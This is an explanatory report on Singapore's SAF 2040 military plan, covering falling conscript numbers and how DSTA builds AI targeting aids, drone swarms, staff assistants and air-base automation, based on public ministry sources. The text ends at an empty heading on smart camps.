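# Singapore's SAF 2040 plan and the Defence Science and Technology Agency's part in it

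## What SAF 2040 is and why fewer conscripts matter

SAF 2040 is the name Singapore's Ministry of Defence (MINDEF) gave to the military it plans to have by 2040. The Singapore Armed Forces (SAF) will have four services: the army, the navy, the air force and a digital service created in 2022. It will rely more on automation, data, artificial intelligence and unmanned vehicles. The Defence Science and Technology Agency (DSTA), a government body, buys, develops and integrates much of the equipment.

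One reason for the plan is that Singapore will have fewer conscripts. Conscripts and former conscripts fill most of the SAF's ranks, and the country's birth rate has fallen to a record low, which will reduce the number of conscripts about eighteen years later.

### How National Service works

Singapore introduced National Service (NS) in 1967, two years after independence. Male citizens and permanent residents are liable for it. They first serve two years as full-time national servicemen (NSFs), then become NSmen, whom the SAF can call back for training and mobilise in a crisis. That liability lasts until the age of forty or fifty, according to *Speech Transcript by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2018). Ng was defence minister from 2011 to 2025, and much of what is public about SAF 2040 comes from his speeches in the Committee of Supply, Parliament's yearly debate on ministry budgets.

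In 2004 the government cut full-time service from two and a half years to two, and it later shortened the reserve training cycle from 13 years to 10. According to the press report *Leaner SAF 'can still do more'* (2012), Teo Chee Hean, then defence minister, explained that the SAF was relying more on technology and less on large numbers of soldiers. The argument that technology can replace soldiers is therefore about twenty years old, and Singapore has already used part of the gain to shorten service. Ng told reporters in 2012 that planners were not looking to reverse the cuts.

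Chan Chun Sing, who succeeded Ng in 2025, describes the SAF as a set of rings. Active-duty personnel form a high-readiness core that responds first, and 250,000 NSmen whom the SAF can mobilise form the ring around it. In *Speech by Minister for Defence, Mr Chan Chun Sing*, Chan (2026) told Parliament that a population as small as Singapore's can never supply enough regulars (career soldiers) or volunteers to do without NS. An older official figure of 300,000 includes regulars and NSFs as well as NSmen, so the difference between the two figures is not evidence that the reserve is shrinking.

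A smaller intake shrinks the active force sooner than the reserve. The NSFs in uniform at any moment are roughly the last two years' intake, so a fall in enlistment reaches active units within two years. The reserve holds ten or more yearly cohorts, and each new cohort replaces only one of them, so the same fall takes a decade or longer to work through the mobilised force.

### What Ng announced in March 2022

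On 2 March 2022, Defence Minister Ng Eng Hen told Parliament what each service should look like by 2040 (Ng, 2022, *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen*). The army would have redesigned infantry battalions, new armoured tracked carriers and new howitzers, and would move faster and strike harder. The navy would sail Multi-Role Combat Vessels (a new class of large warship), Invincible-class submarines and unmanned vessels. The air force would fly F-15 and F-35 fighters and a new generation of drones.

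All three involved unmanned systems. The air force had just acquired the Orbiter 4, a small surveillance drone. Unmanned patrol boats would begin operating in local waters that year, and a fully unmanned system would start replacing the navy's minehunting ships in 2027.

Ng then said, "To complete that SAF 2040, we will need a fourth service," and named it the Digital and Intelligence Service (DIS). His examples of the digital threat were the ransomware attack that cut fuel supplies on the American east coast in 2021 and the cyberattacks on Ukraine, which Russia had invaded a week earlier. The SAF already had intelligence, communications and cyber units, but for more than twenty years they had supported the other services. As a separate service, they would be directly responsible for a mission, and Ng expected the new status to help considerably with recruitment and careers. He also said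 that if the digital force was then the size of a battalion, it needed to grow to a few brigades and perhaps a division.

MINDEF set up the DIS later in 2022. In 2025 the service added a command for digital systems, with its own AI centre, and another for cyber defence. It added a training command in November 2026, according to MINDEF's *Latest Releases*. The DIS remains much smaller than the army. Of the 958 specialist cadets and military experts who graduated that month, 760 came from the army and 44 from the DIS.

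A fourth service adds to the demand for people just as the supply shrinks. In 2019, the opposition MP Pritam Singh warned that new cyber roles would probably stretch the SAF's manpower further. MINDEF is responding partly by using skills that reservists already have. Chan's plan for 2026 groups NSmen who work in cybersecurity into teams that each help protect one sector of critical infrastructure.

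Two months before the March 2022 speech, Ng called low fertility "a significant structural challenge" in Ng (2022), *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen to Parliamentary Question*, and said the SAF had recognised it some three decades earlier. The March speech does not mention birth rates or set a headcount target, but it does describe a measure to get more out of each cohort. MINDEF had redesigned 1,000 jobs so that men whom the medical rules used to exclude could do them.

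### One force under several names

SAF 2040 is the latest of several labels, without clear boundaries between them. In the 2000s and 2010s the SAF was turning itself into the "3rd Generation SAF", which MINDEF's *3G SAF* describes as an integrated force for a full spectrum of operations. By March 2017 Ng was speaking of a "Next Gen SAF". Two years later Ng (2019), in *Speech by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, called it the "Next-Generation SAF of 2030 and beyond" and said that Singaporeans would celebrate SG75, the country's 75th anniversary in 2040, with it. The 2040 date and most of the hardware, including the F-35s, the submarines and the Multi-Role Combat Vessels, were therefore already in the plans three years before the SAF 2040 label appeared in 2022, and the main addition that year was the DIS.

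Even then, Ng used both the old and new names in the same speech, referring first to "that SAF 2040" and later to a "four-service Next Gen SAF".

The fullest official statement of purpose is a page for SAF leaders, MINDEF's *Leading in SAF 2040*, which has no date. It presents SAF 2040 as the successor to the 3rd Generation SAF and gives four reasons for the change:

- conflict that stays below the threshold of war, including in cyberspace and information
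- new technology with military uses
- the "human and social complexities" of the SAF's own people and of its partners in government and abroad
- finite manpower and money

Scarce manpower is only part of the last reason. Even with plenty of eighteen-year-olds, Singapore would probably still have wanted the DIS and the drones, though reducing crew sizes would perhaps have been less urgent.

### How large is the shortfall?

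The figure that ministers and journalists repeat most often is a one-third fall in manpower, but sources date it differently. In the SAF's magazine, PIONEER, Tham and Teo's *DOING MORE WITH LESS, SAF PLANS FOR SMART PLATFORMS AND TECH* (2018) reported a "projected one-third reduction in manpower" because of falling birth rates, but gave no starting point. In March 2019 Ng told Parliament that the SAF had designed its future force to work with a manpower supply lower "by a third after 2030". A few months later PIONEER reported the drop as coming "by 2030" and as the SAF's greatest internal challenge. Conscripts who would enlist in 2030 were already at school in 2019, so their cohort was easy to count, but "after 2030" leaves the date open.

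Singh was the only speaker to give a baseline. He said in Lim and Singh (2019), a set of opposition speeches from the day before Ng's, that NS numbers would drop by about a third "from the current numbers". The term for what is being counted also varies, from "manpower" to "manpower supply" to "National Service numbers", and the last could include conscripts who serve in the police and the civil defence force.

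The one-third figure most likely comes from an answer Ng gave seven years earlier. In Ng (2012), *Reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen to Parliamentary Question*, he said that the SAF had enlisted about 15,000 men a year in the 1990s. The children of the baby boomers then pushed the intake to a peak of about 21,000 in 2011, and he expected it to taper back to about 15,000. That is a fall of 29 per cent, or roughly a third. If so, the baseline is the 2011 peak, and the reduction is a return to the level of the 1990s.

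Singh's baseline, the average intake of the late 2010s, gives a much lower figure. A one-third cut from it would leave the SAF with about 12,700 men a year, well below anything Ng forecast in 2012. MINDEF may have lowered its forecast since then, but it has not published a series that would show whether it did.

What it has published is two averages. An MP asked in February 2026 for the intake in each of the last ten years, and Chan (2026), in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing*, replied with five-year means, on the ground that single years vary. With Ng's older figures they make this sequence:

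| Period | Men enlisted into the SAF per year |
|---|---|
| 1990s | about 15,000 |
| 2011 (peak) | about 21,000 |
| 2016–2020, average | 19,100 |
| 2021–2025, average | 17,300 |
| Level that Ng expected in 2012 for the long term | about 15,000 |

The average annual intake fell by 1,800 men, or 9.4 per cent, between the two five-year periods. The police and civil defence intakes also fell, so the SAF was not simply losing conscripts to them. Dropping out explains little of the decline, because more than 95 per cent of enlistees complete the two years.

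The 9.4 per cent fall is not directly comparable with the forecast fall of one third, because the forecast concerned the years around or after 2030 and the second average stops in 2025. The forecast may also have started from the peak, from which the intake had already fallen by about 18 per cent. Five-year averages do not show the lowest single year. On these figures, the decline has begun, but the SAF still enlists more men than it did in the 1990s.

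The steeper drop in conscript numbers will come later. *Singapore births fall to lowest since independence* (Tan, 2026) reports that Singapore registered 29,864 births in 2025, down 11.4 per cent from 33,703 in 2024 and the fewest since independence. Some of that fall may be a return to normal after 2024, a Dragon year in the Chinese zodiac. Ng had linked an earlier bulge in enlistment partly to the Dragon year of 1988. The total also includes babies whose parents are neither citizens nor permanent residents, so resident births are a better guide for NS. *Speech by Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong Committee of Supply Debate 2026* (Gan, 2026) gives a preliminary count of about 27,500 resident births, the lowest on record. The fertility rate fell to 0.87 children per woman, from 1.24 a decade earlier.

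A little over half of those babies are boys, so about 14,000. The SAF, police and civil defence together enlisted an average of 21,300 men a year in 2021–2025, so the boys born in 2025 would fill only about two-thirds of a yearly intake, even before any emigrate or fail a medical examination. But they turn eighteen in 2043, and the men who reach that age in 2040 were born in 2022. The record-low births therefore matter mainly for whether the SAF can keep its ranks filled after 2040.

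Immigration will soften the fall in conscript numbers, but nobody can yet say by how much. Gan expects Singapore to take in 25,000 to 30,000 new citizens a year until about 2030, and the sons of immigrants serve too. One of his examples was a boy who arrived in 2007 at six months old and is now doing NS. Gan still warned that with fewer citizens it would become "increasingly difficult" to meet defence needs.

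### From the 2022 plan to the "high-low" mix

Later budget debates added detail to the plan and gradually changed its emphasis. Ng's *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2023) has a section headed "Building the SAF for 2040 and Beyond", and later in the speech he said that about half of the navy's vessels would eventually be unmanned. When an MP said a year later that NS cohorts "will be coming down", Ng corrected him in *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* (2024), saying that they had already shrunk. The main purchase that year was eight more F-35s, which brought the number on order to 20.

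In March 2025, under the heading "Building the SAF for SAF 2040", *Speech by Minister for Defence, Dr Ng Eng Hen* (Ng, 2025) announced plans for two more submarines, a new infantry fighting vehicle and drone centres in the air force and the army. Ng also described a cost imbalance that expensive platforms do not fix. By his figures, an attacker can fire a hundred drones for about $15 million, while the defender may spend nearly $250 million to stop them.

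Chan addressed that problem in his first budget speech as defence minister, in February 2026. He said the SAF would build a "high-low" mix, in which cheap commercial systems, mainly drones, complement costly conventional ones. He announced three Gulfstream G550 maritime surveillance aircraft for the high end and suggested inexpensive drones for maritime security at the low end. The reasons were mostly cost and speed of adaptation, and Chan did not present drones as a solution to the manpower problem. He told MPs that unmanned platforms still need people, only "different types of manpower", and that he preferred to call them remotely piloted.

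The current minister did not use the label "SAF 2040" to present his plans in that speech, but it appeared in the 2025 budget speech and remains on MINDEF's leadership page, so it has some official standing. The programme continues. In October 2026 the army unveiled the Next Generation Infantry Battalion, which Ng had promised in 2022. Each of its rifle companies has five platoons instead of three, along with two sections that specialise in unmanned systems and four types of drone.

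Smaller and more scattered units need more leaders for their size. Wong (2026), in *No change in number of NSFs in leadership roles even as cohorts shrink*, reported Chan's forecast that the SAF will keep training about as many commanders as before as cohorts shrink. If the SAF holds that number steady, the entire drop in NSFs will be in other jobs.

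## What DSTA does and the AI systems it builds for operations

DSTA handles much of the equipment that should help the SAF manage with fewer conscripts, and it builds the facilities that the equipment needs. The agency is a statutory board under MINDEF, which means it has its own act of Parliament and chief executive.

In 1966 the ministry had three engineers to evaluate weapons and technology, former prime minister Lee Hsien Loong recalled in a speech (Lee (2025), in *SM Lee Hsien Loong at DSTA 25th Anniversary Dinner*). DSTA dates from March 2000, when eight MINDEF departments merged. They included procurement, research, land and computer systems (Singapore Statutes Online, *Defence Science and Technology Agency Act 2000* (2000)). That mix helps explain why one agency now works on submarines, underground ammunition stores and office software.

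Lee said Singapore buys what the market offers, adapts it, and develops its own technology only when nothing suitable is on sale or when secrecy brings an advantage. Reducing crew sizes was an early part of DSTA's work. The agency added features to the navy's Endurance-class landing ships that helped cut the crew from 130 to 65, according to DSTA's *25 Years of Innovation*.

*How many employees work at Defence Science & Tech?* (2025), from the data vendor Revelio Labs, estimates that DSTA has 3,546 employees. MINDEF's *Defence Science and Technology* gives an official figure of 5,000, but this covers scientists and engineers across the SAF and several defence technology bodies, not DSTA alone.

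### Who else builds the technology

DSO National Laboratories is Singapore's largest defence research organisation. It develops new technology, while DSTA turns technology from DSO and elsewhere into equipment that units can use. The company ST Engineering designs and manufactures equipment. The three often work together, and they developed the navy's unmanned patrol boat with the navy. ST Engineering also makes its own deals. In February 2026 it agreed to work on drone swarms with the American company Shield AI (Gosselin-Malo, 2026, *Shield AI, ST Engineering join forces on fine-tuning drone swarms*). DSTA has a separate partnership with Shield AI.

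The armed services write software too. Wong (2026), in *RSAF trials AI-enabled tools that speed up mission planning*, describes the air force's team, RSAF Agile Innovation Digital (RAiD), as a start-up unit for AI and data analytics. Some of its members are volunteers, many of them NSmen who work for technology agencies in civilian life. One RAiD tool, QualiFly, digitised the qualification process for air force engineers and shortened it from six months to four. Chan (2026) cited that result in *Written Reply by Minister for Defence Chan Chun Sing to Parliamentary Question* and said that all four services have innovation units.

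The DIS is a fighting service, so its main job is to use technology on operations. Its analysts study threats and support strike missions. It also helps develop image-recognition software, and in 2025 its digital command sent software engineers to Exercise Wallaby, the SAF's yearly exercise in Australia, for the first time (DOTC (2025)). This work overlaps with DSTA's, but the services' teams mostly fix and extend tools for users they sit beside, while DSTA is responsible for delivering large systems to the whole SAF.

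### The 2025 strategy

In September 2025 Ng Chad-Son, then DSTA's chief executive, presented a strategy of agility, innovation and resilience that DSTA shares with MINDEF and the other defence technology bodies. His reasons were cyberattacks, disinformation and the spread of cheap commercial technology, with drones in Ukraine as the clearest example (Rahmat (2025), in *DSTA to ramp up robotics, AI, cyber capabilities amid shifting threat landscape*). Agility means adopting technology faster, and innovation means turning new technology into a military advantage. By resilience, Ng Chad-Son meant systems that recover quickly from disruption, while Lee meant a stronger defence industry and supply chain.

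Lee criticised DSTA's old practice of gathering requirements exhaustively, studying every option, negotiating the best price and then delivering systems that "hopefully work perfectly from the start, but more often do not". He wanted the agency to accept more risk, improve systems after delivery and push back when the SAF asked for something impractical.

DSTA has adopted block contracts, which give it more flexibility across several suppliers, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore’s DSTA seeks wider partnerships to advance robotics and AI capabilities*. Its investment arm, Cap Vista, funds start-ups, and a new Horizon Tech Office pairs young companies with DSTA's engineers and possible military users.

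Lee also raised a problem that faster buying creates for a conscript force. Reserve units train once or twice a year, so new equipment can take a year or more to reach most of the SAF. In Ukraine, he said, drone models and tactics change every few weeks. One small remedy is an agreement with the gaming company Razer to adapt its controllers for drones and robots, which Lee expected to save NSmen a lot of training time.

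Ng Chad-Son led DSTA from May 2024. Roy Chan, his deputy for operations, succeeded him on 1 September 2026, according to MINDEF's *Change in Chief Executive of Defence Science and Technology Agency* (2026).

### Data-driven, AI-enabled and automated

These words often appear together, but they describe different things, and a system can be one without being the others.

- A data-driven system gathers information and presents it in time to affect a decision. DSTA's Air C2 Hub, which dates from 2000, combines data from radars and other sources to track aircraft around Singapore and warn the RSAF about suspicious ones.
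- An AI-enabled system does something that would otherwise take human perception or judgement, often with a model that has learned from examples. The Command and Control Information System (CCIS), which DSTA and the SAF developed together, includes software that recognises objects in video from the Heron 1, a large surveillance drone.
- An automated system carries out a task without a person performing each step, with or without AI. The RSAF's A330 tanker aircraft can refuel other aircraft automatically, and DSTA, the RSAF and Airbus have obtained full certification for this, according to a headline in Asia Pacific Defence Reporter (2026).

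All three need a digital core of networks to carry data, a cloud to store and process it, and a data architecture, meaning the shared formats and rules that let one system use another's data.

The broadband system that DSTA delivered in 2005 for the network in Singapore uses telecom companies' existing fibre. Troops in the Australian bush have no fibre, so at Exercise Wallaby in 2025 the agency trialled drones that carry 5G equipment and create a temporary network wherever the army is operating (DSTA, *Accelerating Innovation from Lab to Battlefield*, 2025).

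DSTA is further along with the cloud, having delivered the MINDEF Commercial Cloud, which supplies computing power on demand. For more secure environments, DSTA has added graphics processors, the chips that run most AI models, and a pipeline for building and releasing software updates.

The CCIS illustrates what the data architecture does. When an analyst drops a pin on a target, every other user of the system can work from the same pin. Without shared data, someone has to read out the coordinates or retype them.

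### Changing software during an exercise

The CCIS is the most established of DSTA's AI systems for operations. The SAF first used it in a command post in 2021, at Exercise Forging Sabre, a strike exercise held every two years. MINDEF's *Factsheet* (2023) describes how it works. Drones, aircraft and soldiers send in what they see, and the image-recognition software marks objects of interest in the Heron 1's video. Other software then matches the available weapons to the targets and proposes a plan, which can cover several targets in one mission. The plan accounts for the weather, conflicting flight paths and likely damage to the surroundings. Commanders use these proposals to decide on a strike.

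The SAF brought a more advanced version to Forging Sabre in Idaho in September 2025. The larger change was that RAiD, taking part for the first time, worked with a DSTA team to modify applications during the exercise. MINDEF's *Fact Sheet* (2025) calls this approach "Software as a Capability". The developers used AI-assisted tools to connect new data sources to the CCIS while the exercise was running, according to *Speech by Senior Minister of State for Defence, Mr Zaqy Mohamad* (2026). Software engineers in Singapore also updated Pinpoint, a tool for finding relevant footage in large collections of media, for colleagues at Forging Sabre (DOTC).

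Defence Minister Chan said the force could now add capabilities "without having to wait for the next exercise cycle" (MINDEF's *Exercise Forging Sabre 2025 Showcases the SAF’s Adaptability and Hones Multi-level Integration* (2025)). That would be a real gain, since the next cycle is two years away, but it depends on having programmers close to the fighting, who are also scarce. MINDEF's accounts do not include a count of the changes or of any that went wrong. The CCIS itself is past the trial stage, since the SAF has relied on it at three successive Forging Sabre exercises.

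### RC3 and the drone swarm

The Robotics Command, Control and Communications system (RC3) lets one person direct many unmanned systems through a single interface. DSTA and the army demonstrated it to Prime Minister Lawrence Wong on 9 April 2026, and DSTA's *Driving Tech Innovations at Speed* (2026) sets out the sequence:

1. One operator uses RC3 to send a swarm of surveillance drones over a built-up area.
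2. Software turns the drones' images into a 3D map.
3. Computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, helps turn the drone feeds into a set of targets.
4. The targets go to units that can strike them: rocket artillery, fighter jets or Apache attack helicopters.

The strike in the demonstration was simulated, but the parts have been through tougher tests. The army and DSTA were already trying out having one operator control several small drones in 2023. At Forging Sabre two years later, the SAF flew 24 small drones, up from 11. De Souza (2025) reported in *Ex Forging Sabre ramps up use of unmanned assets* that ten of them were Ascent Spirits, a commercial model that, with a module DSTA developed, can fly as a swarm under one operator.

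Exercise Wallaby followed that autumn, with a swarm of 50 drones. DSTA's mapping software stitched thousands of aerial images into one map, covering an area 25 times larger in an hour than before. DSTA did not give the area in square kilometres, so it is hard to judge how much of a city the system could map in an hour. DSTA also tested a "mothership" drone that releases smaller drones in flight and connects to the robotics control system.

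The "one operator" in these accounts is the person at the controls. A swarm of 50 drones still needs other people to transport, launch, recover and repair it, and DSTA does not say how many.

RC3's common interface may matter more to a conscript army than the size of the swarm. The system also controls ground robots and unmanned boats, and DSTA designed it so that engineers can add new models without soldiers needing much retraining. An NSF serves for only two years, and an NSman may return to a unit that has different drones. If the controls stay the same, both spend less time retraining. So far the public evidence for RC3 comes from trials and showcases, and DSTA has not said that it is in service.

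### Planning helicopter flights and calling air strikes

The clearest measurements come from two tools the RSAF was testing at Exercise Wallaby in October 2026. The first, the Helicopter Decision Support System, cut the time to plan a mission from two hours to 20 minutes. Previously, two or three planners worked out a route on paper maps, reading the contour lines and allowing for weather and troop positions. Pilots sometimes missed the best time to fly because the plan was not ready.

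The new system divides that work among software agents. Each agent processes one kind of data, and another layer of software combines the results into a draft plan. The system suggests routes to the pilots, and a person has to approve the plan. At the time of Wong's report, the RSAF had used the system on five flights and improved it after each one with the pilots' feedback.

Its developers describe it as "white-box" AI, meaning that users can see how it arrived at a route. They next want to add machine learning so that the system can learn from the routes that crews accept, change or reject. The cut to 20 minutes therefore seems to have come from software that does not yet learn from its users. Adding that ability could improve the system's suggestions, but it could also make them harder to explain.

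The second tool, an app called Digitally-Aided Close Air Support (DACAS), cuts the time troops need to call in an air strike by 50 to 80 per cent. Before an attack, troops on the ground and strike controllers go through a 12-step checklist, which they used to do by voice. Hills could block the radio, and pilots sometimes read back the wrong coordinates, so the two sides had to go back and forth until they agreed. The app sends the information digitally and takes friendly and enemy positions from the SAF's existing Battlefield Management System.

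The public description of DACAS includes no machine learning, and the planned improvements are to the display, so that pilots can read it more easily in combat. DACAS is data-driven by the definitions above, and it saves time by replacing speech with data. DSTA developers worked on the app with the RSAF. For the helicopter tool, Wong names a developer from RAiD, and DSTA's part is less clear.

Both tools are still in field trials. The results concern speed, and there are no comparable figures for route quality or errors in strikes. The RSAF has not said whether a helicopter mission now needs fewer planners. It says the tools give pilots and controllers more time to make decisions and prepare for contingencies, which is useful but does not by itself reduce the number of people a squadron needs.

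### Gaia, an assistant for staff work

Gaia, short for Generative AI Assistant, is mainly for office work, helping MINDEF and SAF staff find information, draft reports and answer policy questions. DSTA developed it in 2023 and unveiled it in September 2025, according to a Straits Times article on Magzter. The agency presented it as a working tool, not an experiment, so it appears to be in service.

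Gaia runs on large language models, which learn to produce text by training on huge amounts of it. Malay Mail's *Singapore’s DSTA unveils Gaia, a generative AI tool to revolutionise defence capabilities* (2025) quotes a DSTA statement that the agency can switch between models and use whichever suits the task. Being able to switch also gives DSTA some protection if a supplier withdraws a model or falls behind.

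In a separate project aimed more directly at operations, MINDEF, DSTA and DSO agreed in March 2025 to work with the French company Mistral AI on adapting its language models to help the SAF interpret information and make decisions (Defense Mirror, *Singapore’s Defence Ministry Partners with France’s Mistral AI to Develop Generative AI*, 2025). The agreement was to develop models and is not evidence that commanders are using them.

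### Shield AI and "sovereign" autonomy

DSTA and the RSAF began working with Shield AI in March 2025 to develop software that can fly drones. The company's product, Hivemind, is a set of tools for building such software. According to Shield AI (2025), it includes a development environment, a catalogue of ready-made behaviours, mission controls, and middleware, which connects the autonomy software to the rest of the machine.

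The partners extended the agreement to a wider range of drones in February 2026. Singapore's engineers and aircrew can now use the Hivemind development kit to design, test and deploy their own mission software. Their feedback led Shield AI to change the kit within six months. According to Shield AI (2026), the resulting software can steer a drone around no-fly zones, avoid threats and respond to unexpected conditions without human intervention.

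Brandon Tseng, the company's president, said Singapore was heading towards "true sovereign autonomy", which in his view only the United States has so far. He defined this as a country's ability to develop and field its own AI pilots across its platforms. He also said autonomy can separate military strength from population size, which is close to the strongest argument for SAF 2040. But Tseng's company sells the software, and the announcement named no Singaporean aircraft that uses it in service. The promise in the headline was to "progressively field" autonomy, so this is best treated as a development programme.

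"Sovereign" here means that Singapore can write and change a drone's behaviour without asking Shield AI. This is useful because the SAF can keep its tactics secret and adapt them quickly. But the development kit is an American company's product. If Shield AI stopped supporting it, or the US government restricted its export, DSTA would probably keep the software it had already written but find it harder to update or move to new drones. How much harder would depend on licence terms and access to source code, which the partners have not made public.

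The day before the extension, Zaqy Mohamad warned of a wider danger, that Singapore could "no longer assume uninterrupted access to cutting-edge technologies". Using several suppliers is one way to reduce the risk. DSTA and the RSAF are also exploring Lattice, software from another American company, Anduril, that would help drones work together and alongside crewed aircraft. A second supplier protects Singapore if one company fails, but an American export restriction could affect both.

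## How air bases and army camps are being automated

MINDEF announced the Smart Airbase in March 2018 and smart camps that June, about four years before Ng used the name SAF 2040. Both later became part of the wider plan. MINDEF's *Enhancing the SAF's Operational-Readiness and Servicemen's NS Experience through Digitalisation and Innovation* (2022) covers smart camps as part of the SAF's "next-generation transformation". In an interview, the air force chief, Major-General Kelvin Fan, described an "RSAF 2040 transformation" and named smart airbases as a priority (Asian Defence Journal's *Major General Kelvin Fan, Chief of Republic of Singapore Air Force*).

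The air base programme is meant mainly to get aircraft into the air quickly during a conflict, while smart camps are intended mainly to spare conscripts queues and paperwork. The army also hoped that smart camps would need fewer people in their stores.

### Getting aircraft ready with fewer people

An air base has to launch the right number of aircraft, in the right configuration, at the right time, according to MINDEF's *The Republic of Singapore Air Force's Smart Air base of the Future* (2018). Before a fighter takes off, ground crews inspect it, fix any faults and load its weapons, and the runway has to be usable. The RSAF's Air Power Generation Command oversees this work at every base. The plan is to connect all of a base's systems to its command post, where decision support systems would recommend actions and a commander would decide.

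Manpower was one reason for automating from the start. Brigadier-General Gan Siow Huang, who then led the command, said it was preparing to work with "a leaner workforce" (Koh (2018), in *MINDEF, SAF Saves $158M Through Innovation; Launches IPPT PayNow*).

Engineers check each aircraft before and after it flies. The RSAF wants sensors in the hangars and small ground robots to do these checks instead. It was testing the sensors in 2018. By June 2021 it had improved the software that detects and classifies defects and started testing the robots, according to MINDEF's *New Technology Enablers for the Republic of Singapore Air Force's Smart Airbase* (2021). The RSAF has not published how much time the system saves or how many defects it misses. The number of missed defects matters more, because an engineer who cannot trust the system will have to repeat the inspection.

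The RSAF's reported savings in everyday maintenance come from simpler tools, most of which its own engineers developed. One is SwiftEye, a robotic arm with a camera that lets an engineer look inside a Chinook helicopter's fuel tank without crawling into it. *Robotic Inspection Arm, 3D-Printed Light Mount Win Innovation Award* (Teo, 2023) described it as already in use. Another tool automatically spins a wheel-speed detector to test the F-15SG fighter's skid control, which engineers used to do with a pneumatic drill gun.

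| Task | Change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting a Chinook's fuel tank | From three people and up to eight hours to one person and one hour | In service, 2023 |
| Testing the F-15SG's skid control | 83 per cent fewer man-hours a year for the team | In service, 2022 |
| Calibrating the F-15SG's compass | From about five hours to about half that | New procedure, 2018 |
| Washing a Chinook in an automated shed | 80 per cent less manpower and 60 per cent less water | In service, 2026 |

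The fuel tank inspection used to take as many as 24 man-hours and now takes one. But the percentages apply to single tasks, and the RSAF has not said how often its engineers do them. None of the four tools needs much AI, if any. With SwiftEye, a person still steers the arm and looks for the fault.

Predictive maintenance is meant to reduce the number of faults that engineers find at the last minute. The Smart Fleet Management System would analyse aircraft data and recommend repairs before a part fails. DSTA and the RSAF were developing it in 2018, and its trials had not yet begun in 2021.

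The RSAF made more progress in automating orders for spare parts. Staff used to enter each order by hand and wait for the main depot to deliver. A newer model predicts demand and orders parts in advance, so that engineers have them when needed. By June 2022 the RSAF had begun piloting the model on its Chinooks and planned to extend it to other aircraft. MINDEF said that the model shortened maintenance but did not say by how much.

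### Loading weapons, moving supplies and guarding the fence

The munitions loader would reduce crew sizes more directly than anything else in the programme. Loading weapons onto a fighter normally takes three people, but the new machine needs one operator, a saving MINDEF put at "up to 66%". Its Mecanum wheels have angled rollers around the rim that let it slide sideways as well as drive forwards, which helps in a crowded hangar.

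MINDEF expected to put the loader into operation in 2021, once trials were complete. Janes (2021) called the savings "potential", and they remain unconfirmed because the RSAF has not published results from service. The two-thirds reduction also applies only to the loading team, not to everyone a base needs to arm its aircraft.

Driverless vehicles were at an earlier stage. In 2021 the RSAF and DSTA were testing commercial models to carry supplies and personnel around a base. The vehicles could follow pre-programmed routes, and the plan was to add an app for calling one on demand. Collin Chng, who managed the work at DSTA, said in DSTA's *Taking Flight with Smarter Airbases* (2021) that there were no established approaches, so his team had to develop its own safety tests before trials could start. There is no published figure for how many drivers the vehicles would replace.

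The RSAF planned to try drones that patrol the base perimeter, detect and track intruders, and send live video to one person who controls several drones. They would work alongside security troopers, which would allow fewer or better-directed patrols. The original 2018 plan also included facial recognition at the gates and "drone-catcher" drones to bring down intruding ones. In 2021 the patrol drone trials were still only planned, and no results have appeared since.

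### Repairing a damaged runway

Runway repair best shows how the parts of a Smart Airbase should work together. If an attack leaves craters in a runway, the base has to find them, decide which to fill first and route its aircraft around the rest. Usually, people go out to look for the craters, which is slow and dangerous.

Under the new method, one operator sends up several drones to survey the runway. According to Analytics Insight's *Singapore Air Force and Navy Embraces Data Analytics, AI and Robotics*, each carries a camera and a lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. AI software detects the damage and classifies it, for example by crater size. It also colour-codes the defects by type and records their locations.

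The drones divide the survey among themselves. DSTA added an algorithm that lets them coordinate their routes and reorganise when something goes wrong. If one drone's battery fails, the others take over its share, so the operator does not have to replan the survey.

The results then go to a decision support system, which ranks the repairs and recommends taxi routes. Ranking is hard because a fighter can take off from part of the runway, so the best order depends on where the craters are as well as how big they are. If there are ten craters, filling three small ones at one end might open a long enough strip even when filling the largest would not. The strip is also useless if another crater blocks the taxiway that leads to it. The software has to weigh the repairs against the flights the base needs to launch, and commanders then choose what to do.

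Filling is the least automated part of the repair work. In 2018 MINDEF said that unmanned ground vehicles would help with repairs, but in its 2021 update it mentioned them only for inspecting aircraft. Repair crews would therefore still be needed, even if one operator could do the survey.

The RSAF began testing the drones in early 2018, and trials were still under way in 2021. In October 2022 it demonstrated runway repair to Zaqy Mohamad at Paya Lebar Air Base, but MINDEF's *Senior Minister of State for Defence Mr Zaqy Mohamad Affirms the RSAF's* (2022) does not mention drones in that part of the visit. Neither the RSAF nor DSTA has published survey times for the two methods, or the share of craters that the software classifies correctly. The design is well developed and has been through trials, but any saving remains unproven without those figures.

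### What had reached the air bases by late 2026

In early 2026 the RSAF was upgrading its Tengah and Changi bases with what Fan called "smart digital capabilities, unmanned vehicles, robust infrastructure and upgraded defence systems". GBP's *Focus on Resilience* (2026) gave the same list in February. Fan's main reason for the upgrades was to keep the bases working during disruption, though he also mentioned better working conditions. He did not say which Smart Airbase functions were already running or how many people they had freed.

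Air Power Generation Command won the Minister for Defence Award in 2018, when it was testing the first prototypes, and again in July 2026. MINDEF's *IGNITE Innovation Symposium 2026 Award Winners* (2026) credits the command with taking the programme "from Smart Airbase vision to operational reality", which is the strongest official claim of progress. Some of the systems are therefore probably in regular use by now, but the citation doesn't identify them or give any figures.

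The two bases are also expanding because the RSAF will leave Paya Lebar from 2030. A new 3,660-metre military runway opened at Changi Air Base East in September 2026 (Devaraj (2026), in *RSAF moves operations to new runway in Changi Air Base East*). It has its own navigation system, and cables and barriers that can stop a fighter in an emergency, all of which are standard for a military runway. The RSAF has not announced any automated damage survey or repair system for it. The move lets the air force build automation into new facilities, which is usually easier than adding it to old ones.

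At Sembawang Air Base, the RSAF and the Singapore University of Technology and Design (SUTD) opened the Design·AI Fab Lab in March 2026. It gives air force personnel AI, design and fabrication tools so they can make and test prototypes near the people who will use them. One problem under discussion is how to move helicopter blades, which weigh more than 160 kilograms each, through congested areas. Teams could simulate different routes or design equipment that reduces the load on technicians. SUTD (2026) promised solutions in "hours and days instead of months and years", but it has not yet reported a finished product from the lab.

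### Smart camps: drawing a rifle without a storeman

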